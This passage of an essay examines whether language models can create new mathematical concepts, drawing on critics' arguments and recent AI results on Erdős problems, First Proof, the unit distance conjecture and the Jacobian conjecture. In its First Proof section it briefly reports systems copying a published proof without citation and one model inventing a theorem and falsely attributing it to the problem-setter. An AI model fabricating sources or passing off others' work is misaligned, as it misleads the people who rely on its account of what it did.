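In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote *The Einstein AI model* in response to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf had been a straight-A student and was shocked to find himself an average researcher. He couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, except fairly useless variations on known theories. He thinks models have the same weakness. They do very well in exams, where somebody already knows the answer, but breakthroughs come from questions nobody has asked, often ones that contradict the textbooks.

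Wolf calls what models do "manifold filling". A manifold here is a smooth surface. If known facts are points on the surface, the model fills in the gaps between them but never leaves it. He expected AI to soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this would not count. In mathematics, he wants a connection between unrelated fields that opens a new area of research.

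Wolf was describing the models of early 2025 and did not say that models could never do this. He blamed their training, which rewards obedience. His claim that LLMs had produced no new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts is now out of date. Mizuno's proof of the Kanade–Russell identities depends on a cubic polynomial and a set of inequalities that nobody had put together before GPT-6 Astra did. His demand for new questions still stands, because the question in this case came from Kanade and Russell.

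In *Language models*, Vishal Misra (2025), a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that an LLM trained on physics from before 1915 would never derive relativity, even with unlimited computing power, because it cannot reject absolute time and propose spacetime. The example needs an earlier cutoff, since the training data could include both ideas. Einstein gave up absolute time in 1905, and Hermann Minkowski introduced spacetime in 1908.

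Misra (2026), in *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, explains the limit using two measures. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a sequence is, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The digits of π look random, and nobody can guess the next one from statistics alone, yet a very short program generates them all. LLMs are trained to predict real text more accurately, a goal based on Shannon's measure. Misra concludes that the model learns the outputs and not the program behind them.

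The training goal doesn't imply that language models can only recombine. A network that guesses the digits of π at random has an average loss of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits per digit, while one that calculates them has a loss of zero. The goal therefore rewards finding a program that calculates the digits, but it's unclear whether training will find one. Experiments with planetary orbits had mixed results. The network of Vafa and colleagues learned separate rules of thumb, while Liu and colleagues changed the set-up and got a network that represented Newtonian forces.

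### Zahavy's missing jump

In January 2026 Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to specify which kind of reasoning language models lack. He used a classification of reasoning by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who explained it with a bag of beans. The rule is that all the beans in the bag are white, the case is that these beans came from the bag, and the result is that these beans are white.

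Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result, and it is certain. Induction goes from cases and results to the rule. You draw many handfuls, find only white beans, and conclude that all the beans in the bag are white. Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. You find white beans on the table next to the bag and guess that they came out of it. The guess may be wrong, but it would explain why they are white. Zahavy also uses "abduction" for inventing a new rule to explain a surprising result.

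He then asks which of the three could have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory gets wrong, and there was hardly any. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on, as Newton assumed. Astronomers still blamed Mercury's odd orbit on the unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. A program that adjusted its theory to reduce its errors would have had almost none to reduce, and might well have kept Vulcan as the explanation for Mercury's orbit.

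Deduction starts from axioms and so cannot supply them. Zahavy concedes that a modern LLM could notice that a constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time. It could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions of 1915. It might even have avoided the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and Grossmann had nearly the right equations but dropped them, because they wrongly believed the equations failed to give Newton's law for weak gravity. A program could have found the false assumption by leaving out one assumption at a time.

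Zahavy argues that Einstein reached the equivalence principle by abduction. In Peirce's terms, the rule is that everything released inside an accelerating lift appears to fall at the same rate, and the result is that everything released near the Earth falls at the same rate too. The inferred case is that standing in a gravitational field amounts to standing in an accelerating lift. Zahavy thinks that Einstein made this inference by imagining what a physicist in the lift would see and feel, and that a system with only text cannot do this. To overcome this limit, he proposes a world model, an AI system that simulates physical surroundings and lets an agent intervene in them, for instance by cutting the lift's cable.

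Zahavy is convincing about what induction and deduction could not have done in this case, but his evidence that LLMs can't do abduction is much weaker. He accepts that the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver guesses a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap, but says they leave out the physical sensation. In ARIA's invented chemistry world, GPT-5.5 worked out five rules that no text contained. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on sensation, and his main evidence for that is Einstein's recollections of how he thought.

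It isn't clear what would count as sensation in mathematics. Zahavy says his proposal is meant for the physical sciences and that mathematicians may have other guides, such as generality or minimality, though he holds that they too need a jump. Ramanujan's closest equivalent to an experiment was probably working out decimals by hand, which a model that can run code does far better than he could.

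### Cheap novelty and scarce judgement

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, see no fundamental limit on AI creativity. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI discoveries in the first two categories and put a question mark in the third. Their mathematical example of a new framework is the conservative matrix field that connects many formulas for π.

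Shalyt and colleagues argue that a program can easily generate millions of new ideas, but that it is much harder to estimate what an idea will be worth and how much work it will take to find out. The best physicists have an intuition for this, but they seldom write it down, so models have little to learn it from. Shalyt and colleagues add that training pulls models towards the consensus of a field, whereas Einstein held on to an unpopular idea for a decade.

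The point about consensus seems too broad for mathematics. When a verifier checks the attempts, any correct proof earns a reward, however unusual. The point about judgement is better, because no verifier scores how worthwhile a question is.

### Gangloff's four routes to new mathematics

Gangloff, of the University of Ostrava, gives the most careful version of this argument for mathematics in a position paper from August 2026. He builds on Zahavy but thinks that Zahavy's single jump is several abilities, and that being good at one does not make a system good at the others. He describes four ways mathematicians have found new concepts, but does not claim the list is complete.

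One route is to turn something people already do into a mathematical object. In 1936 Turing defined a machine modelled on a human clerk who calculates by following a rulebook. George Boole had earlier turned reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" into algebra.

The analogical route is to borrow ideas from the sciences. Joseph Fourier broke the flow of heat down into waves, and mathematicians turned his technique into a general theory that no longer involves heat. Kolmogorov's use of entropy is another example. Gangloff is most hopeful about this route because a world model might identify physical quantities worth borrowing.

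New concepts can also come out of a stubborn problem. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves all equations of the fifth degree. Some, such as x⁵ = 2, can still be solved with arithmetic and roots, while others, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, cannot, and no list of examples would explain why. Évariste Galois assigned each equation a group, a collection of permutations of its solutions, and showed that the group's structure determines whether the equation can be solved this way.

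The remaining route is to connect distant fields, and Gangloff separates an easy version of this from a hard one. A 2021 project on knots is an example of the easy version. A machine-learning model found a strong correlation between algebraic and geometric quantities that mathematicians could already compute, and a person then had to find the theorem that explains it. The hard version is to connect two fields when there is nothing yet to compute on either side.

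He makes a similar distinction for conjectures, and his example of a hard one is Gerhard Frey's approach to Fermat's Last Theorem. Frey supposed that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ had a solution and used it to build the curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ), which mathematicians had little reason to study before. Kenneth Ribet proved that this curve would lack a property called modularity, and Andrew Wiles, with Richard Taylor, proved that curves of this kind always have it, so the equation has no solution.

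Gangloff argues that in each hard case, somebody had to invent the type of thing to look for. The problems given to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve already specified this. He thinks nothing in language models' training makes one practice stand out as worth turning into an object, even though that training includes more records of mathematicians at work than any person has seen.

### The argument in four steps

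Put as strongly as possible, and mostly in Gangloff's terms, the argument runs:

1. Language models produce new mathematics by recombining moves that they learned in training or found by search.
2. Recombining moves can only turn up candidates of a type fixed in advance.
3. A new concept is a new type of candidate.
4. So a language model cannot produce a new concept, however much computing power it has.

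The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Gangloff admits that he has not proved that models only recombine. He infers it because nearly every headline result was a counterexample or a construction when a system chose its own search target. He also cites a study in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of narrow tricks instead of a general procedure, though he calls this indirect evidence on a much smaller scale. Castelvecchi had made a similar observation in May 2026, writing that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature.

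Another possible explanation for the pattern is that people mostly ask for things they can check. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) ranks new concepts as the highest form of creativity, but recommends testing models on specific objects first because they are easier to verify. Gangloff's pattern also leaves out problems that people posed, including Mizuno's identities, which are statements about every whole number. Because his premise allows for moves that a model discovered by itself, it is hard to imagine a proof that would count against it.

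A small experiment in *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) comes closer to testing the premise directly. The researchers trained networks on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, in which zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. They then tested the networks on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. The networks failed, even those first trained on English text without digits or mathematical symbols. When the researchers held back a different digit, the networks could handle it, so zero was especially difficult. The networks improved a great deal after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those first trained on English needed about half as many.

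The larger of these networks has 124 million weights, about a hundredth as many as talkie, and it had to answer without first reasoning or experimenting. By the paper's dates, people took some 2,400 years to get from a Babylonian placeholder to zero as a number, which Brahmagupta defined in 628. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) cites the experiment and leaves open whether LLMs can form new abstractions, though it suggests that making models larger may not be enough.

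The premise about fixed types holds for FunSearch, whose designers left it one function to write, but not for a model that can write any text. Anything that can write sentences can define a group in general, in ordinary words, as a set with an associative rule for combining two members into a third, a member that changes nothing, and a way to undo each member. Lean also lets an author define a new type of object in the middle of a file. For a system that searches among texts, the type already includes every definition anyone could write down. More search could therefore reach new definitions even if, as Gangloff replies to people who trust in scale, it only explores a type more thoroughly.

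The argument therefore depends on using "recombining" in two senses. If it means picking out objects of a given type, the pattern of results doesn't show that models can do nothing else. If it means arranging old pieces in any way, models certainly recombine, but so did Galois, since Joseph-Louis Lagrange had already studied permutations of the solutions.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about minds. As Zeng and colleagues explain it, a learner cannot guess at a concept that its present concepts are too weak to express, so learning can never lead to a more powerful set of concepts. If this were right, the same limit would apply to people, who nevertheless developed the concept of zero.

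### "Cannot" and "very unlikely to"

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^z, which is never zero. (Computers round very small numbers down to zero, and many programs discard improbable tokens to keep the text sensible, but neither is essential.) In principle, then, a model has some chance of writing any proof that fits within its length limit, including one that introduces a new concept. So it is strictly false that a model cannot write such a proof, but this shows little about its ability, because a program that picks letters at random could write the proof too.

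The size of the chance matters far more. Suppose a proof has 10,000 tokens and only one token is correct at each point. The chance that a model writes the proof in one attempt is the product of the probabilities of choosing each correct token. If each probability is 0.9, the product is about 10^(−458), and no computer will ever produce the proof this way. If each is 0.999, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and at 0.9999 it is 37 per cent. Real proofs are easier to produce because many wordings work and a model can go back and correct mistakes. But small improvements per token still greatly increase the chance of completing a long proof.

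Training provides those improvements. To raise accuracy from 0.9 to 0.999, it has to make the model's errors a hundred times rarer. But a verifier can only reward attempts that succeed, and at odds of 10^(−458) none ever will. Developers therefore need problems that the model already solves occasionally, and they rely on the model applying what it learns from them to harder ones.

Repeated sampling helps once each attempt has a reasonable chance of success. If that chance is p, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 in 22,000, the probability of at least one success in 100,000 attempts is about 99 per cent. When p is 10^(−458), even a trillion attempts raise the probability only to about 10^(−446). Sampling also needs a verifier to identify the correct proofs, since only four or five of the 100,000 attempts would be expected to succeed.

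A verifier that can check a proof piece by piece helps much more. If the 10,000 tokens form 100 lemmas (intermediate statements) with proofs of 100 tokens each, and each token has a 0.9 chance of being right, a lemma's proof comes out right about once in 38,000 tries. The whole proof then takes about 3.8 million short tries on average, which is feasible without any improvement in the model. But somebody has to choose the 100 lemmas, and Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it helps prove the theorem.

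### Choosing what to prove

All these calculations start from a theorem that somebody has already picked. A system could have excellent odds of proving anything people gave it and still have no idea which statements were worth proving. Lean would accept any number of true and pointless ones, and Raz and colleagues' 1,693 formulas for π show how easily a program can turn out true statements in bulk. Misra, too, has written about this problem. Columbia University's *Talks & Media* lists an essay of his from February 2026 called *AI Can Prove Theorems. It Can't Pick Which Ones Matter.*

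Gangloff considers automating the choice of definitions. A system could propose definitions, count the theorems that follow from each, and keep those that yield the most. He calls this a partial rescue, because the scoring can't begin until there is a type of candidate to score. That objection is weak if the candidates are simply texts.

The amount of work required is a bigger obstacle. Covering systems helped Sierpiński ten years after Erdős used them, so to score that one definition fairly, an AI agent would have had to do a good part of the research that came later. Agents could do this faster than people did, but they could hardly do it for millions of definitions. They would need to guess which few deserved the effort, and Shalyt and colleagues find this judgement missing. Cheaper computing would ease the problem, which suggests that the difficulty is practical rather than fundamental.

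### A test for new concepts, and what would refute the critics

Gangloff's rough test for a new concept is that it tends to be short and reused, and that it should open up results nobody could prove before. A definition can open up such results only by shortening proofs, since anyone can replace the defined word with its definition wherever it occurs and still have a proof. But that proof may be far too long for anyone to find. Suppose a proof takes a million tokens without the concept and 10,000 with it, and a system gets each token right with probability 0.999. The concept then raises the chance of getting the whole proof right from about 10^(−435) to 1 in 22,000. A system trying to prove hard theorems would therefore have a practical use for new definitions.

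Covering systems pass the test, but GPT-6 Astra's cubic polynomial is harder to judge. It is short and has already proved useful elsewhere, but a polynomial is a very familiar object, so it looks more like a method than a concept. Newton's rule for fractional exponents, which is a technique, would also pass, so the test is better at separating concepts from counterexamples than from good techniques.

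Each critic would need different evidence to change his position. A single model that derived relativity from physics that predates it would refute Misra, but no failure could confirm his claim, because nobody has unlimited computing power. Zahavy would be wrong if an LLM without a world model, trained only on text from before 1907, proposed the equivalence principle by itself. Deriving equations from the principle would not be enough, since he already expects models to do that. Wolf would want a model to produce a question that led to a fruitful new field, which would take years to establish.

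Shalyt and colleagues suggest that if AI systems kept inventing good theories in artificial worlds but not in ours, the cause might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or too hard to test, rather than a weakness in the systems. The mathematician Timothy Gowers finds current models weak at judging which approaches are promising. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), however, he refuses to say that they will never do something, and he thinks the gap will probably close quite soon.

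Gangloff says he would be wrong if a system proposed a new category of object, rather than a new member of an old one, and the category's consequences later justified it. He knows of no such case and calls his position "a bet that could lose". He took this position in August 2026, and the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared that November, so the proof is an obvious place to look for such a category.

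## The first research problems solved by language models, to May 2026

The results that Gangloff was trying to explain began with a mistaken claim. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers.

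None of this was new, though mathematicians value a good literature search. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quotes Igor Pak of UCLA, who finds ChatGPT "fantastic in finding the right references".

That same month, Ernest Ryu, also at UCLA, used ChatGPT to answer a question from 1983. Yurii Nesterov had invented a fast way to find the lowest point of a function, in which each step depends partly on the steps before it. Nobody had proved that it always settles down instead of overshooting back and forth forever. ChatGPT repeatedly gave Ryu wrong proofs, but the steps before each mistake were often correct and useful, so he fed those back and asked again. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. The result was new, but the system's autonomy was low because Ryu did all the checking.

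In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle solved an Erdős problem by itself. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case in which nobody could find an earlier solution. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Aristotle wrote its proof in Lean, which made it reliable but hard to read. The paper presents the proof as ordinary mathematics. ChatGPT drafted much of the text, and the author checked the proof by hand.

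Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* quotes a TechCrunch report that 15 Erdős problems had gone from open to solved since Christmas, and that AI was credited in 11 of the solutions. The software engineer Neel Somani pasted one problem into ChatGPT and had a full proof 15 minutes later. The model had found a 2013 forum post in which Noam Elkies solved a similar problem, but ChatGPT's proof differed in important ways and covered more. The mathematician Terence Tao counted eight problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself and six on which it had found and extended earlier research.

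These answers were new, but most were reached by standard methods. Tao told Quanta Magazine that the models are very good at searching long lists for easy problems, and that their successes are scattered in "a big sea of unreported failures".

### First Proof

Old problems are a poor test because a solution may already exist in a forgotten journal. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, tried to avoid this by setting ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one in about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk. They tested roughly 20 candidates on GPT and Gemini models and kept only questions for which the models found no earlier answer that the team had missed. They then published the questions with encrypted answers and gave everyone about a week to try them.

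According to Quanta Magazine, AI systems had solved over half of the ten problems by the deadline, 13 February 2026, with varying amounts of human help. This count is rough because the organisers did no formal grading. Castelvecchi reports that only one solution had been verified in Lean, and that in May it was still unclear whether some of the others were correct.

Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and one of the organisers, was not impressed by the early trials, according to comments to the New York Times relayed in heise's *Can AI deliver new mathematical insights?* He thought the models could string known arguments together confidently and correctly. On real research, though, they reminded him of a bad student who knows where to start and finish but not how to get from one to the other. He had not yet seen a plausible case of a language model producing a truly new idea or a fundamentally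 new concept.

The best evidence against him at that point was probably a January preprint about shuffling cards. All the orderings of a deck can be arranged in a network in which each link swaps two cards. The orderings that lie between two given ones form an interval, and five mathematicians wanted intervals that were as complex as possible by a certain measure. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines to find them. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the five, noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group worked out what the short program did and found that the intervals were enormous hypercubes, which are cubes in higher dimensions.

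Nobody had asked for hypercubes, which researchers had not noticed in about 50 years of work on these networks. But AlphaEvolve was only raising a score, and people recognised the cubes in its output, so Hairer could reasonably have stood by his remark.

The organisers ran the next round themselves. At the end of May, they gave ten new problems to four publicly available systems, each of which had up to 24 hours and no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs, and seven problems received at least one passing solution. A system from ETH Zürich and Aarhus produced passing solutions to six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a simple prompt, did so for five at a total cost of $117. A UCLA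 system built around the same model also did so for five, but cost $4,799.

One of these problems shows recombination clearly. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof he replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles that stretch and shrink in prescribed ways, so that a system couldn't simply quote his theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve the new problem fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years.

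Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. One followed his paper line by line in places and reused his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Another cited two older authors on Möbius bands but not Schwartz. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have flagged such a solution for plagiarism if a person had submitted it. In their experience, the systems did best on problems similar in structure to results already in the literature.

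The outcome was different for the question of whether a randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. Three specialists had needed four to five weeks to show that it can't. The Zürich and Aarhus system proved this differently, with a stronger intermediate result than theirs, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless. The proof used known tools, but the argument was new, and it seems fair to count it as evidence against Hairer's claim about ideas, though not against his claim about concepts.

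On a geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the man who had set the problem. *From Solvers to Research* notes that in the third round, in October 2026, a wrong proof could earn negative marks, while a blank page scored zero.

First Proof can't show whether models produce new concepts, because its questions include all the definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether a system can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

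### Erdős problem 1196

Better evidence against Hairer's view came in April 2026. Castelvecchi reports that Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196. Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

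The problem is about primitive sets. A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no member divides another. The primes form one such set, and so do the numbers with exactly two prime factors (4, 6, 9, 10, 14, …). Each member *a* has the weight 1/(*a* log *a*), where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum of these weights stays below the same fixed limit for every primitive set. For the primes, the sum is about 1.637.

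In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the set's total is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best earlier result, by Jared Lichtman at Stanford, had 1.399 in place of 1.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, 2026) developed the model's proof into a general method. The method starts with a whole number and repeatedly divides it by a random prime power. When the current number is n, each power of a prime p that divides n is chosen with probability log p / log n. For n = 12, the possible divisors are 2, 4 and 3, with probabilities of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. These add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

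Each number in the resulting chain divides the one before, so a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of landing on each member therefore add up to at most 1. The process can also run in reverse, starting at 1 and moving to larger and larger multiples. With the right probabilities, the chance that this chain ever lands on n is very close to 1/(n log n) when n is large. These chances almost equal the weights in the problem, so the weights of a primitive set of large numbers can't add up to much more than 1, as the conjecture states.

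Lichtman compared the model's approach to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". People who tried the problem had usually begun by translating it into probability theory, but GPT-5.4 Pro kept it in terms of whole numbers. Tao pointed out that the model's proof still contained a link to probability, which the chains make explicit.

Alexeev and colleagues also explain why the older approach stopped making progress. In hindsight, much of the earlier work used a different chain, which always divides by the largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. In the same argument, that chain gives a limit of about 1.78 instead of 1. The better probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function, which number theorists have used for more than a century, but nobody seems to have tried them on this problem since 1935.

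The answer was new, and in substance so was the method, because experts lacked the technique and have used it again. With small changes, it proves another conjecture from 1966, gives a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem that no primitive set has a larger total than the primes, and settles a corrected version of a conjecture by Banks and Martin that many had seen as unifying the whole subject. Other mathematicians have adapted the idea to polynomials and permutations. However, the method doesn't give the best known constant in one related inequality, and it seems to be of little use for a version of the problem in which the members need not be whole numbers.

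The case that the chain is a new concept is weaker. The chain is short and people reuse it, so it passes Gangloff's rough test, but random chains and von Mangoldt's function were both already very familiar.

After Price chose the problem, the system worked almost entirely on its own. A similar run proved the other 1966 conjecture. For the new proof of Lichtman's theorem, however, people supplied the downward chain and suggested two of the main lemmas. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called the result on problem 1196 "reasonably interesting".

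### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a much more famous conjecture of Erdős, about the maximum number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane.

A square grid does fairly well. A point in the middle of a large grid has four neighbours at distance 1, but it has 16 at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 at distance 1. Using 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 instead of 65 gives 32 neighbours. Multiplying by another prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number again, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger.

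In 1946 Erdős worked out the best balance, which gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that every large enough set has fewer than n^1.001 pairs, and likewise for any other fixed exponent above 1. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and William Trotter proved the best known upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3).

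The model disproved the conjecture by showing that infinitely many point sets reach a fixed exponent above 1. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, in which the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^(−38). Will Sawin, one of the paper's nine authors, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). The upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3.

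#### How the construction works

Each grid point can be treated as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Some primes split into two factors in this system, as 5 does into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing 2 + i by 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1, so two points that differ by this number are one unit apart. Erdős's grid gets its many unit steps by using more and more primes of this kind.

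The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. Adding numbers such as √5 and √13 can split a single prime, such as 101, into more and more factors. In a suitable system of degree 2f (a measure of its size), 101 splits into f pairs of mirror-image factors. The different ways of choosing from each pair give a number of unit steps that grows exponentially with f.

The construction works because the number of points, n, also grows exponentially with f. Suppose that n is 1024^f and that each point has on average 2^f neighbours at distance 1. Since 1024 is 2¹⁰, each point has on average n^0.1 neighbours, however large f becomes, and the number of pairs at distance 1 is about n^1.1. The true figures are much less favourable, but the same reasoning applies.

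The difficulty is that enlarging a number system normally spreads its members out, which can wipe out the gain. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build endless towers of number systems in which this effect stays under control. The proof chooses a tower in which 101 keeps splitting completely at every level. (Using one prime was Sawin's simplification. The model's original proof used a larger fixed collection.)

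*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that assumes only two published results from this older theory.

#### Where the ingredients came from

Almost every part of the proof has a precedent. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used splitting primes in a similar way to produce special numbers. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs. Hendrik Lenstra had used such towers to make codes. According to Alon and colleagues, the new idea is to let the number system grow without limit in order to count numbers of length 1. Two of them, Melanie Matchett Wood and Victor Wang, were uneasy about how the model had used earlier work. Wood pointed out that its paper did not properly cite closely related ideas that the model must in some sense have known.

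Sawin explains why people had not found the construction by generalising Erdős's grid in the obvious way. For any larger number system that is kept fixed, the calculation gives exactly Erdős's bound again. Nothing in that result suggests that a growing sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often leads nowhere.

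Erdős was so sure the conjecture was true that most people had not looked for a counterexample. Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. This is plausible, though easy to say in hindsight.

A later experiment suggests that other models could find the idea too. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a multi-agent system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, arrived at the same central design after 15 rounds of exploration. But its developers ran it after OpenAI's success, so they already knew that the problem was worth the effort.

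#### What specialists thought of it

Gowers at first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. (He doesn't say that this is what happened.)

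Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of growing size while keeping the primes small. He guesses that the full list is fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem, the number of distinct distances between points. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and he thinks no earlier AI proof came close to that standard.

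Arul Shankar went further and said the paper shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. The model's written reasoning partly supports this. For most of it, the model tries to build a counterexample using a wide range of mathematics, and once the crucial idea appears, the model works it out methodically. Litt called the result the first produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself.

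The model worked with very high autonomy. People gave it the problem, it wrote the mathematics in one go, and they then used another AI tool to improve the presentation. The result is also a new answer to what a standard book on the subject calls possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry.

It is harder to say whether this is a new method. Bloom asked whether the proof had taught people anything about discrete geometry, and answered with a "moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory has more to offer the subject than anyone suspected, but it doesn't introduce the kind of powerful new geometric tool that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Sawin tried to extend the approach to distinct distances and to unit distances in three dimensions, and met serious obstacles in both cases. So far the technique has been less reusable than the one from problem 1196,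 although it solved a far more famous problem.

None of the nine authors credited the model with a new concept. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at the company Axiom, told Physics World at the end of May that building theories was "completely out of reach right now" and would probably remain human work for some time. Gowers disagreed about the timing, guessing in a footnote to his comments that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

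## The counterexamples of summer 2026 and what they suggest

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. His evidence was a 216-character formula he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Experts called the conjecture the hardest problem yet solved by AI, according to a press report quoted by Human Progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced ten more results, including the first non-sofic group and a new bound on Ramsey numbers. Gowers asked why the best-known of these results all show that something exists.

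### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The map (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has an inverse of the same kind, (x, y) → (x, y − x²). The map x → x² has no inverse, because it sends both 2 and −2 to 4.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches tiny volumes near each point. It is the determinant of the square table of the map's partial derivatives. If it is not zero at a point, the map has an inverse near that point. For the map x², the determinant is 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

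In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map, possibly with complex numbers, must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces an earlier version of the question to Ludwig Kraus in 1884. With one variable the answer is yes, because a constant derivative means the map is ax + b. Most people expected the same with more variables, and Stephen Smale included the problem in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century.

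Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For (0, 0, −1/4) this is clear at a glance. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, which gives

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

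f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The determinant takes more work, but some substitutions make it manageable. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, sets them out, following an explanation by David Speyer. Let u = 1 + xy, γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z and w = γu, and then let

C = γx, P = 4w − 3w² + 2γ, Q = w² − w³ + γw

Multiplying out shows that f₁ = Q/C², f₂ = P/C and f₃ = C. The determinant of a chain of maps is the product of the determinants of its steps:

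| Step | Determinant |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) → (x, γ, u) | x³ |
| (x, γ, u) → (x, γ, w) | γ |
| (x, γ, w) → (C, P, Q) | 2γ² |
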